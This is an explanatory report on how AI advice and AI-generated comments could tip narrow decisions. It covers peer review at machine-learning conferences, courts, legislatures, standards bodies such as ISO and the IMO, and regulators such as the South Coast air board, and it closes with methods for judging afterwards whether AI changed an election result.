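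### A legislature with nine undecided members

A legislature has hundreds of members, but under party discipline most of them vote with their party whatever they hear in the debate. If a chamber of 435 has 213 members committed to each side and nine undecided, a bill needs five of the nine to reach 218 votes. Each undecided member then has the same 27 percent chance of deciding the result as a member of the committee, compared with less than 4 percent if all 435 members tossed coins. A committed member's vote can also decide the result, but an argument is unlikely to change it.

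The legislature resembles a small committee only when the two committed blocs are nearly equal. If 216 members were committed to voting for the bill and 210 to voting against it, the bill would need just two of the nine undecided votes and would have a 98 percent chance of passing. Making each undecided member 1 point more likely to vote for it would raise that chance by only about 0.3 points.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. All 212 Democrats and two Republicans opposed it, and a third Republican voted "present", which counts for neither side. If one more Republican had voted "present", the bill would have failed on a tie. Nothing suggests that AI advice played a part, but it could have defeated the bill by changing one wavering supporter's mind.

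Democrats won 260 House seats in November 2026, so 43 Democrats would have to vote against a party-line bill to defeat it when every member is present. AI advice to individual members will seldom matter in such votes. Advice to party leaders could matter more, because a change in their position moves a whole bloc of votes at once.

### Peer review, the best-measured case

The effects of AI advice on small panels are easiest to measure at machine-learning conferences, where thousands of panels work under similar rules each year. Three or four researchers review and score each paper. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then recommends acceptance or rejection in a summary called a metareview. Acceptance is a threshold decision, and it can change a young researcher's career.

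Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, used a program that detects AI-written text to examine all 28,028 reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They estimated that reviewers had written at least 15.8 percent of them with AI help. Almost half of the papers had at least one such review.

To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews and identical scores from the other reviewers. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6 out of 10, the difference was 4.9 points.

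The AI-assisted reviews gave scores only about 0.14 points higher on the ten-point scale. With nearly four reviews per paper, one such review raises a paper's average score by just under 0.04 points. A later study, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), helps to explain how such a small increase could matter. It analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences and found that, at ICLR, each extra point of average score multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 28. At that rate, an increase of just under 0.04 points raises the odds by about 13 percent, close to the 13.8 percent that Russo Latona and colleagues found. A paper with an even chance of acceptance would gain about 3 percentage points, while a clearly weak or strong paper would gain almost nothing.

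This agreement shows that the effect is plausible, but not that AI caused it. Reviewers who use AI may be busier, less experienced or more lenient than those who don't, and matching similar papers doesn't control for those differences. Russo Latona and colleagues tested how strong a hidden difference would have to be to undermine their result for borderline papers, and found that a small one could be enough. If it made one paper in a pair just 7 percent more likely than the other to receive an AI-assisted review, the effect might no longer be statistically significant.

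Sharma and colleagues also found that AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient, but mainly towards weak papers. When another reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. For better papers the gap almost disappeared, so most of the leniency went to papers far from acceptance. This leniency towards weak papers also explains why AI-assisted reviews had seemed to favour AI-assisted papers, which were more common among the weak submissions.

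Area chairs seem to have given AI-assisted reviews slightly less weight. These reviews matched the final decision 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for human reviews. But area chairs use AI too, and each has more influence than a reviewer. At ICLR 2025, up to 49 percent of metareviews showed signs of substantial AI use. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, those with an AI-assisted metareview had 24 percent higher odds of acceptance.

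Again, the direction of cause is uncertain, because a chair may decide first and then ask a chatbot to write up the decision. When Sharma and colleagues had a model write metareviews alone for 230 papers, it accepted 19 percent, whereas the real chairs had accepted 47 percent. If chairs had copied such a model's verdicts, AI-assisted metareviews would have been harsher than human ones rather than kinder.

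### Are the reviewers still independent?

Having several reviewers is useful because they notice different things. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 60 papers from ICLR 2026. AI reviews of the same paper were more similar to each other than human reviews were (0.88 versus 0.81 on a measure of text similarity). The AI systems' scores also correlated much more strongly with each other (0.49) than with the human scores (0.15).

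Authors can exploit traits the AI reviewers share. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers without adding scientific results, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points.

Reviews with similar wording can make different criticisms, so text similarity is an indirect measure of independence. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to list the problems each reviewer raised and counted how many appeared in more than one review of the same paper. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. A third reviewer added an average of 6.1 new problems for 2026 and 5.5 for 2027.

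Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Having a model rewrite human reviews without changing their content raised the overlap by less than 1 point, so shared style explains little of this gap. But unflagged reviews also became more alike, and if every pair had changed only as much as the unflagged pairs did, the overlap would have risen by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Undetected AI use could explain those 3.7 points, but we can't tell from Gusev's data whether it does.

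Two reviewers may mention the same serious flaw because it is there, so more overlap isn't necessarily bad. It harms the panel's judgement if the reviewers make the same mistakes or overlook the same problems. Gusev did not measure whether the criticisms were correct.

### A randomised test

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how AI affects decisions, in an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One policy banned the use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved a tenth to the ban.

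The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of those under the permissive policy. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

Many reviewers ignored the rules, which made the two groups more alike. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it prohibited. Still, the policy changed behaviour. A detector classified 59 percent of reviews of papers moved to the ban as human-written, compared with 37 percent under the permissive policy.

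These figures allow a rough check on the earlier estimate. Each paper had nearly four reviews, and about 0.8 more of them involved AI under the permissive policy. If every such review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, as the 2024 comparison suggested, the acceptance rate under that policy should have been about 2.5 points higher. It was half a point lower, and the trial was large enough to make an advantage of more than about 1.7 points unlikely. The trial is therefore hard to reconcile with the earlier effect, unless that effect came mostly from reviews written outright by AI, which both policies prohibited.

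The trial leaves open the possibility that AI help pushes some papers above the acceptance threshold and others below it, changing which papers are accepted but not the acceptance rate. The organisers compared average results, so they also did not test whether reviewers who used AI were more likely to make the same mistake about the same paper.

### Judges, politicians and boards

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a random-sample survey in which more than 60 percent of the 112 federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30 percent had used one for legal research. A trial judge often decides alone, so AI advice that changes the judge's mind changes the ruling. On a three-judge appeal panel, one judge's vote decides the case whenever the other two disagree.

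Judges who consult the same chatbot don't necessarily reach the same conclusion. In Ross v. United States, a 2025 appeal in Washington, DC, the court had to consider whether everyone knows that a hot car is dangerous. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), the majority and the dissent both cited ChatGPT's answers to their own questions to support opposite positions. The wording of a question can evidently matter more than the model's lean, and a chatbot that agrees with each judge would tend to harden a split. The article also compares a judge who privately runs a contract through a model to one who commissions an "expert report that no party retained or can cross-examine".

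If judges followed a model, their rulings might become more literal. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a popular language model on cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions resembled those of students. Whether this would be an improvement depends on how much discretion a judge should use. *Judge AI* put the model in the judge's place, and the survey counted only how many judges use AI, so neither shows whether AI advice changes a judge's ruling.

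The evidence about politicians is mostly anecdotal. In 2025 Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law on replacing stolen water meters, and the law's sponsor later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. A small shift in opinion could not have changed the outcome of a unanimous vote, but the chatbot did determine the text the councillors voted on.

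No study appears to have measured whether an AI assistant has changed how a legislature, a company board or a central-bank committee voted. Boards and central banks would be hard to study the way researchers have studied peer review, because each makes few comparable decisions and most keep their members' individual assessments private.

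## How exposed are regulators and standard-setting bodies?

Bodies that set technical standards are easier to study than company boards because many publish their vote counts. A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the layout of a document file or the amount of a drug that may remain in meat. Companies can often ignore a standard, but governments refer to standards in laws and contracts. A country that bans imports meeting an international food standard may also have to defend the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

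### How a draft becomes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, have one member per country, usually a national standards institute. Committees write the drafts, and a country that joins a committee as a participating member has to vote on them. According to ISO, a draft passes its main ballot if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The second test includes votes from countries that did not help write the standard.

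ISO and IEC don't count abstentions when deciding whether a draft passes, so a country that moves from no to abstaining helps the draft. If 30 participating members vote, the draft needs 20 in favour, but if three opponents abstain instead, it needs only 18. ISO and IEC also disregard negative votes that come without technical reasons. Finding such reasons used to take an objector some work, but a language model can supply plausible ones in minutes.

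The European bodies CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight in votes. They use the EU Council's two thresholds, 55 percent of members and 65 percent of population, but leave countries that abstain out of both counts. Germany, France, Italy and Spain could stop a standard that the other 30 members supported. ETSI, which sets European telecommunications standards, has companies among its members and gives the larger ones more votes. If members cannot agree, a proposal needs 71 percent of the weighted votes. Since 2023, EU law has allowed only national standards bodies to take the main decisions on standards the European Commission requests.

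The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's protocols, doesn't count votes. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and the group's chair decides whether it has reached rough consensus. Rough consensus means that the group has dealt with every serious objection, even if some people still disagree. Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) argues that a group might have rough consensus with five people in favour and a hundred against, if it has already answered every technical problem the hundred raise.

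Under this rule, recruiting supporters in principle achieves nothing. But one good objection can stop a proposal that everyone else supports. The chair decides which objections are good, and so has a great deal of influence, though participants can appeal the chair's decision.

### How few people set a national position

ISO asks its members to make drafts widely available for comment, and treats those comments as the basis of the national vote. Few people have the time and technical knowledge to comment. In practice, most national institutes rely on a mirror committee, a group of experts who follow one international committee's work and advise on how the country should vote. Many of these experts work for companies with a stake in the result.

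Suppose 32 countries vote on a draft, so 22 must approve it. In one country, a nine-member mirror committee decides by simple majority. If the other eight members are each equally likely to vote either way, a member has a 27 percent chance of deciding the country's vote. If each of the other 31 countries has a two-thirds chance of approving the draft, the country's vote decides the international result 15 percent of the time. The committee member has about a 4 percent chance of deciding whether the standard passes, compared with about 1 in 940,000 for a voter deciding the result in the earlier example of a 52 percent forecast among 10 million people.

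Most drafts are much less contested. If each of the other countries had a 90 percent chance of approving, the committee member's chance would fall to about 1 in 7,500.

In the contested example, an influence that made every country 1 percentage point more likely to approve the draft would raise its chance of passing by about 4.8 points. That is about twice the effect of the same shift on a nine-member committee, but much less than its effect on an evenly split national election.

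### Microsoft's file format

In the 2000s, some governments began to prefer document formats that were international standards. ODF already had that status, and Microsoft wanted it for Office Open XML (OOXML), the format of its Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. OOXML entered an accelerated ISO and IEC procedure, and the first ballot ended in September 2007. The ballot was open to 104 countries, 41 of them participating members, according to the ISO announcement reproduced in gotze.eu's *OOXML has not achieved the required number of votes for approval* (2007).

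The Office Open XML draft failed its 2007 ISO vote. Linux Pro Magazine's *ISO Rejects Microsoft Office Open XML Format* (2007) reported 53 percent in favour and 26 percent against. The 53 percent covers only the participating members, which split 17 to 15, while the 26 percent covers all 69 countries that voted yes or no, 18 of which voted no. The draft exceeded the limit on negative votes by one country. Five countries would have had to switch for it to reach two-thirds of the participating members, though Leenaars (2007) estimated in *ooXML* that it would take fewer than a handful.

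The national votes behind these totals sometimes depended on very few people. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national group shortly before it voted, and the group approved the format by 25 to 6. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support in return for joining, and said this broke its policy. The Swedish institute then annulled the vote because one company had voted twice, and Sweden abstained. FFII's *OOXML fails to get approval, but ISO process continues* (2007) called the Swedish episode a purchase of votes and alleged that the Portuguese committee had excluded Microsoft's competitors. FFII was campaigning against the format. A Swedish yes would have raised support among participating members from 53 to only 55 percent, which was not enough to approve the draft.

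National bodies had submitted 3,500 comments, and their delegates met for five days in February 2008 to deal with them. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. ISO (2008) announced that 75 percent of the participating members' votes were now in favour and 14 percent of all votes were against, so the format became a standard. The participating members had voted 24 to 8, and the draft would have failed again if three of the 24 had voted no.

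Norway was among the countries that changed their votes from no to yes. Most of its committee opposed the format, but officials at the national institute made the final decision. An adviser could therefore have decided Norway's vote by persuading only those officials, whatever the committee thought. Thirteen of the committee's 23 members later resigned. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the international result, but ISO and IEC rejected their appeals.

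### Drug residues and shipping emissions

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies run jointly, sets international food standards. In July 2012 it voted 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, to adopt limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs grow faster and leaner, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one delegation had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied. AASV's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Standards* notes that this was the commission's fifth attempt to agree on a limit.

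In conclusions reproduced by 3tres3 (2012), ministers from the EU, which bans ractopamine, regretted that the Codex commission had set an international standard by a simple majority of only two votes. Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* (2012) predicted that the limits would help exporters such as the United States challenge bans at the WTO, which presumes that food rules based on Codex standards are legitimate. The EU kept its ban, so the two-vote majority changed the legal position more than it changed trade.

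The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, came close to adopting its Net-Zero Framework, which would combine a fuel standard for ships with a charge on their emissions. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), 63 countries voted to move it forward in April 2025. The IMO met to adopt it that October, but Saudi Arabia proposed a year's delay. The delay passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). The United States had threatened countries that supported the framework with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees.

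If four of the 57 countries that voted for a delay had switched sides, the vote would have ended in a tie. But adopting the framework takes two-thirds of the votes. If the same 106 countries had voted on adoption, it would have needed 71 votes, so 22 of the countries that wanted a delay would have had to support it. A small shift could have kept the talks going that week, but probably couldn't have produced an agreement.

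Bureau Veritas reports that the delegates also disagreed about how the amendment should take effect after adoption. Under the usual tacit procedure, an amendment takes effect unless enough countries object within a set period. Under an explicit procedure, it would take effect only once enough countries had accepted it. A government that does nothing therefore helps the amendment under the tacit procedure and obstructs it under the explicit one, so the choice of procedure could matter more than any argument about emissions.

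The delay lasted more than a year. On 30 November 2026, the IMO gave the day it had reserved for the adoption vote to an ordinary committee meeting (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026)). Countries instead agreed on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker than the measures they had agreed to earlier. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and that negotiations on the new text will continue in April.

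The table shows how many countries would have had to switch sides in each ballot.

| Decision | Votes | Needed to pass | Switches that would have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOXML, 2007 | 17–15 among participating members | Two-thirds | 5 |
| OOXML, 2008 | 24–8 among participating members | Two-thirds | 3 |
| Ractopamine limits, 2012 | 69–67 | Simple majority | 1 for a tie, 2 for defeat |
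| Delay of shipping rules, 2025 | 57–49 | Simple majority | 4 for a tie, 5 for defeat |

### Where AI could enter

No standard is known to have been adopted or rejected because of AI input. The votes on OOXML and ractopamine came years before people could consult chatbots, and the IMO vote followed open threats from a powerful government. But the ways AI could influence such decisions are easy to identify.

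Most members of a standards committee comment on someone else's draft. An expert who asks an assistant to write that draft may accept its suggested test method or safety limit without much thought. If experts in other countries then ask the same assistant whether the clause is reasonable, it will probably approve its own suggestion. The national committees would appear to have reviewed the clause independently, even though the same assistant had shaped their judgements.

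AI can also determine which objections people notice. A committee with 3,500 comments and five days to discuss them has a strong reason to use a model to sort and summarise them. In 2025 the Scottish government tried Consult, an AI tool built by the UK government, on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials compared its sorting with their own and found the results almost the same. Such a comparison measures accuracy on common themes, but a summary can get those right and still leave out the one comment that identifies a dangerous flaw. In a technical consultation, that comment matters more than the balance of opinion.

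Regulators also receive comments in bulk, and people faked them before language models made it easy. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign paid for by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million in favour of the repeal, and one college student used software to produce 7.7 million against it. The commission's five members voted 3–2 along party lines, so the comments probably made no difference.

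Language models make fake comments harder to spot because they can word each message differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments the government received. Weiss then told officials and withdrew his comments. People who tried to tell the generated comments from human ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

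An AI service can also produce arguments rather than large numbers of messages. Objector, a British company, helps residents object to building plans near their homes. It searches a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches, according to a Guardian report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). An official who ignores the number of letters may still have to answer each argument in them. The IETF's procedure has the same weakness, because a hundred plausible technical objections could take months to answer, even though a hundred identical messages would not impress a working group's chair.

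### Letters to legislators

The best-known experiment on AI-written messages to officials is Kreps and Kriner's *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023). In 2020 the two political scientists sent about 32,000 emails, written as if from citizens, to some 7,000 US state legislators. Politically active students wrote some of the emails, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the rest. The emails covered gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education.

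Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human letters and 15.4 percent of the AI letters. The difference was statistically significant but small. The two response rates were almost the same on gun control and health, and legislators answered the AI letters more often on education.

At these rates, 1,000 human letters would receive 173 replies, and about 1,120 AI letters would receive as many. For a campaign that can generate letters at almost no cost, the extra 120 don't matter. GPT-3 also wrote far less well than today's models, though legislators now have more reason to suspect that a letter was written by AI.

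A reply shows that the legislator's office treated the letter as worth answering. It doesn't show that the legislator changed position, and Kreps and Kriner did not measure votes. Their experiment therefore supports one step of the argument, that officials often can't tell who wrote a letter. Showing that letters affect decisions requires a case in which officials received a large number of messages and then decided narrowly.

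### The South Coast vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit the nitrogen oxides that form smog. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have set sales targets for electric models, rising from 30 percent in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036, and charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

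A California board voted 7–5 to reject rules to phase out gas appliances. If two of the seven opponents had voted yes, the rules would have passed 7–5. The board then voted 7–4 to consider less strict options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. It usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision (Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*).

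It is uncertain whether AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, confirmed to Takemura that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages, but denied using them in this campaign. Some people cite the case without mentioning this doubt. For example, the California senator who proposed a law in response referred to at least 20,000 comments "generated by AI".

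The evidence that the emails were fake is also thin. Agency staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and only five replied. Two had sent the message and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. People whose names had been misused might also have been more likely to reply. A group of local government associations nevertheless told the legislature that "many" people had disowned their emails.

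Staff also became suspicious because several emails from the same CiviClick address appeared to be from different people, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. These details show careless automation, but an older mail-merge program could also produce them.

The article in which Klink credited the campaign with turning the tide was paid advertising, so he had reason to exaggerate its importance. The board was also under plenty of other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board adopted penalties on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many opponents worried about the cost. Manuel Perez, one of the seven who voted no, said his reason was the burden on homeowners and small businesses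 (Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley*, 2025). Industry lobbying had already weakened and delayed the rules, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades*.

The emails could have decided the vote, since only two members would have had to vote differently to change the result. No published evidence shows that any member would have done so without the emails. Even if every email had been genuine, they would have come from about one in 850 residents, and the total is little evidence of what the others wanted. CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people to get these messages, so at most about 4 percent responded.

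Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area said they had never sent the comments that air regulators received in their names, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that Takemura cites. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages.

The senator's bill, SB 1159, became law on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026)). It excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment or request records under several state laws. The Assembly committee had pointed out in June that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so it was unclear what this would change. The committee proposed making it illegal to use AI to pretend that a real person had contacted an agency. Civil liberties groups objected that officials could identify AI comments only by questioning the people who sent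 them, which might discourage genuine comments.

### Delay, repetition and expert review

Standards usually take years to develop, with several rounds of comments and ballots. The long process gives members time to compare what different advisers told them, and it weakens any influence that fades within weeks, as the effect of a chatbot conversation does. But a long process helps only if the influence comes early. The South Coast agency had worked on its rules for nearly two years, and the emails still arrived in time for a single deciding vote.

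Repeated ballots can correct a mistaken result, but they also favour whoever keeps proposing a draft, because a rejected draft can return while an adopted standard usually stays in force. A proposal with a 30 percent chance of passing each independent ballot would have an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five. OOXML passed on its second ballot, and the ractopamine limits passed on the fifth attempt. A company that could give a draft a small advantage in every ballot would gain more from repetition than one that influenced a single vote.

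The IMO avoided a narrow decision in 2026 by not voting. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a result at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice. When a body seeks broad agreement, one wavering country no longer decides the result, but a few determined opponents can hold up the rest. According to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), most countries backed the framework's basic design, but a handful prevented its adoption.

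Expert review is most useful against false technical claims. Before the Codex vote on ractopamine, independent scientists had found the proposed limits safe, so a persuader could not easily have passed off invented evidence about the residues. Despite that assessment, 67 countries voted against the limits.

Experts can also miss a flaw in the draft itself, or fail to act on one they have found. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of its methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and ISO had adopted it too. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST did not withdraw the method until 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the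 NSA held such a key.

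## Can anyone show afterwards that AI changed a result?

Nobody has established whether the emails changed the South Coast board's decision, even though its twelve members voted in public. It is harder to find out whether AI decided an election, because thousands or millions of people vote in secret. Election courts have long faced a similar problem with counting errors and fraud, and many solve it by comparing the number of doubtful votes with the margin of victory.

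### A margin of six votes

In May 2025 Sarah Pochin of Reform UK won the British parliamentary by-election in Runcorn and Helsby with 12,645 votes, six more than the Labour candidate, according to BBC News' *Reform UK by-election win legal challenge rejected*. If four of her voters had chosen Labour, Labour would have won by two votes. In hindsight, any influence that added more than six votes to Pochin's lead decided the result. Heavy rain in a Labour-leaning street could have done that, and so could a leaflet or a chatbot that persuaded four people to switch from Labour to Pochin.

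AI and the rain would then each have decided the by-election. Four votes were about 0.01 percent of the total, so in an even race with 3 points of shared uncertainty, the chatbot would have raised Pochin's chance of winning by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The claim means even less when AI moves votes in both directions. Suppose chatbots had moved 40 Labour supporters to Pochin and 45 Reform supporters to Labour. Without the switches to Pochin, she would have lost by 74 votes, so one could say that AI won her the seat. But without any of the switches, she would have won by 16 votes instead of six, so one could also say that AI nearly made her lose.

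### When several influences would each have been enough

Lawyers usually test for a cause by asking whether the result would have happened without it. This counterfactual test works badly when the winner had more help than necessary. In the earlier example, a chatbot, a late advertisement and a rainstorm each added 0.3 points to a candidate's lead. The table shows the lead in three elections that differ only in how the candidate would have done without any of the three.

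| Election | With none of the three | With one | With two | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Second | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Third | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

The first election is the earlier example, in which each influence was decisive. In the other two, the candidate would still have won if any one of the chatbot, the advertisement or the rain had been absent. By this test, therefore, none of the three caused the win, although the candidate would have lost if all three had been absent.

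The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a broader test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough for the result. The chatbot passes this test in all three elections. But so does every vote for the winner in a landslide, because each belongs to some group of votes that was just large enough to win. By this test, AI helped cause the result of any election in which a chatbot persuaded even one person to vote for the winner.

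The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern suggested a graded measure of responsibility in 2004. They count how many other things would have to change before the suspected cause became decisive, add one, and divide 1 by the total. A voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1 in a 6–5 vote and 1/6 in an 11–0 vote. The chatbot's responsibility would be 1 in the first election, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third. But applying the measure requires the figures in the table, and after a real election only the last column is available.

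The answer also depends on what "without AI" means. People who had no chatbot might have found the same argument through a search engine or a friend. Measuring the effect of an assistant's lean requires comparing it with the same assistant giving balanced answers, and that difference may be much smaller than the difference from having no assistant.

### Four million people in each group

Experiments are the most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without AI. Suppose researchers randomly divide voters into two groups of n people, give a persuasive chatbot to only one group, and compare the groups' votes in a close race. Even if the chatbot has no effect, the two vote shares will differ by chance, with a standard error of √(0.5/n).

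Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. To meet both requirements, the effect has to be at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first plus 0.84 for the second). For an effect of 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001, the number of people needed in each group is n = 0.5 × (2.8/0.001)², or about 3.9 million. Detecting an effect half that size requires four times as many people.

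| Effect on a yes-or-no choice | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 21 points | 90 |
| 1.7 points | 14,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |
| 0.08 points | 6.1 million |

By the same calculation, the eight-week experiment on basic income could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more on its yes-or-no question. A trial able to detect a 0.1-point effect would need nearly 8 million people, but only 325,000 voted in the Minnesota district that Johnson won.

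Researchers need fewer people if they ask everyone beforehand how they intend to vote. If those answers explain 90 percent of the variation in the final votes, a tenth as many people are enough. Researchers can also study only chatbot users. If 8 percent of voters ask chatbots about an election, a shift of 0.1 points in the whole population means a shift of 1.25 points among those users, which a study could detect with about 25,000 people per group.

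Both methods require planning an experiment before the election, and both rely on what people say about their vote because ballots are secret. Turnout is easier to study because American public records show who voted. In 2010 Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already voted, and withheld it from a small random group. Researchers matched users with the voting records and found that the reminder raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points. A chatbot company could run the same kind of test, but outsiders could not.

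### What investigators can observe instead

Audits such as Voting Monitor's can show that an assistant favoured one side, but not how many people saw the answers or acted on them. A researcher's scripted question may also get a different answer from a real voter's.

The companies' logs would fill part of the gap by showing how many people asked about a race and what the assistant told them. Logs can rule out an effect more easily than prove one. To reverse Poland's 2025 presidential election, about 185,000 voters would have had to switch sides. If all the companies' logs showed that only 100,000 Poles had discussed the election with a chatbot, those conversations could not have changed the result directly. After a 317-vote win like Johnson's, the logs would almost certainly leave the question open, because far more than the 159 voters needed to reverse the result are likely to have asked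 about the race.

Analysts can also compare places. The earlier estimate of Fox News's effect on votes came from comparing towns whose cable company had added the channel by 2000 with towns whose company had not. Popular chatbots become available everywhere at once, so analysts would have to compare places where people use them more with places where people use them less.

Suppose an analyst compares election swings in the 1,500 US counties where chatbot use is highest and the 1,500 where it is lowest, and that counties' swings vary by 3 points for unrelated reasons. The smallest difference the comparison could reliably detect is about 0.3 points. But if the share of voters who consulted a chatbot was 4 percentage points higher in the first group, and the chatbot swayed 1 in 100 of those extra voters, the difference would be only 0.04 points. Heavy chatbot users also tend to be younger and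 better educated, so counties with many of them may swing differently for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

If a company changed its assistant's answers a week before an election, analysts could compare polls taken before and after the change. But a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the comparison could miss a small shift, and other news that week could also have changed opinions.

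### Seats in Berlin and ballots in Croydon

Courts must rule on the evidence they have, so they have developed rules about how much doubt is enough to overturn a result. In Germany, an error matters only if it could have affected who holds seats in parliament. This test became important after 26 September 2021, when Berlin held national, state and district elections and a referendum on the day of its marathon. Some polling stations ran out of ballot papers, and some voters queued for more than an hour.

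According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Bundestag elections must be repeated in 455 of 2,256 polling districts* (2023), the possibility of an effect on seats must be specific and, judging by general experience, not far-fetched. The Social Democrats were only 802 votes short of another seat, and the judges thought it likely that queues and closures at polling stations had kept people from voting. But they disregarded the few ballots cast by ineligible people, because no seat would have changed even if all those ballots had gone to one party.

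The judges ordered a new vote only in the affected districts and those that shared a postal count with them, because they must interfere with an elected parliament as little as possible. The repeat took place on 11 February 2024, more than two years after the election, and the liberal FDP lost one seat as a result.

The CDU/CSU group, which had brought the case, wanted the election repeated in six whole constituencies and argued that officials had failed to record many errors. The judges replied that a complaint fails if nobody can show that an error occurred. The BSW's complaint about the 2025 election failed for a similar reason.

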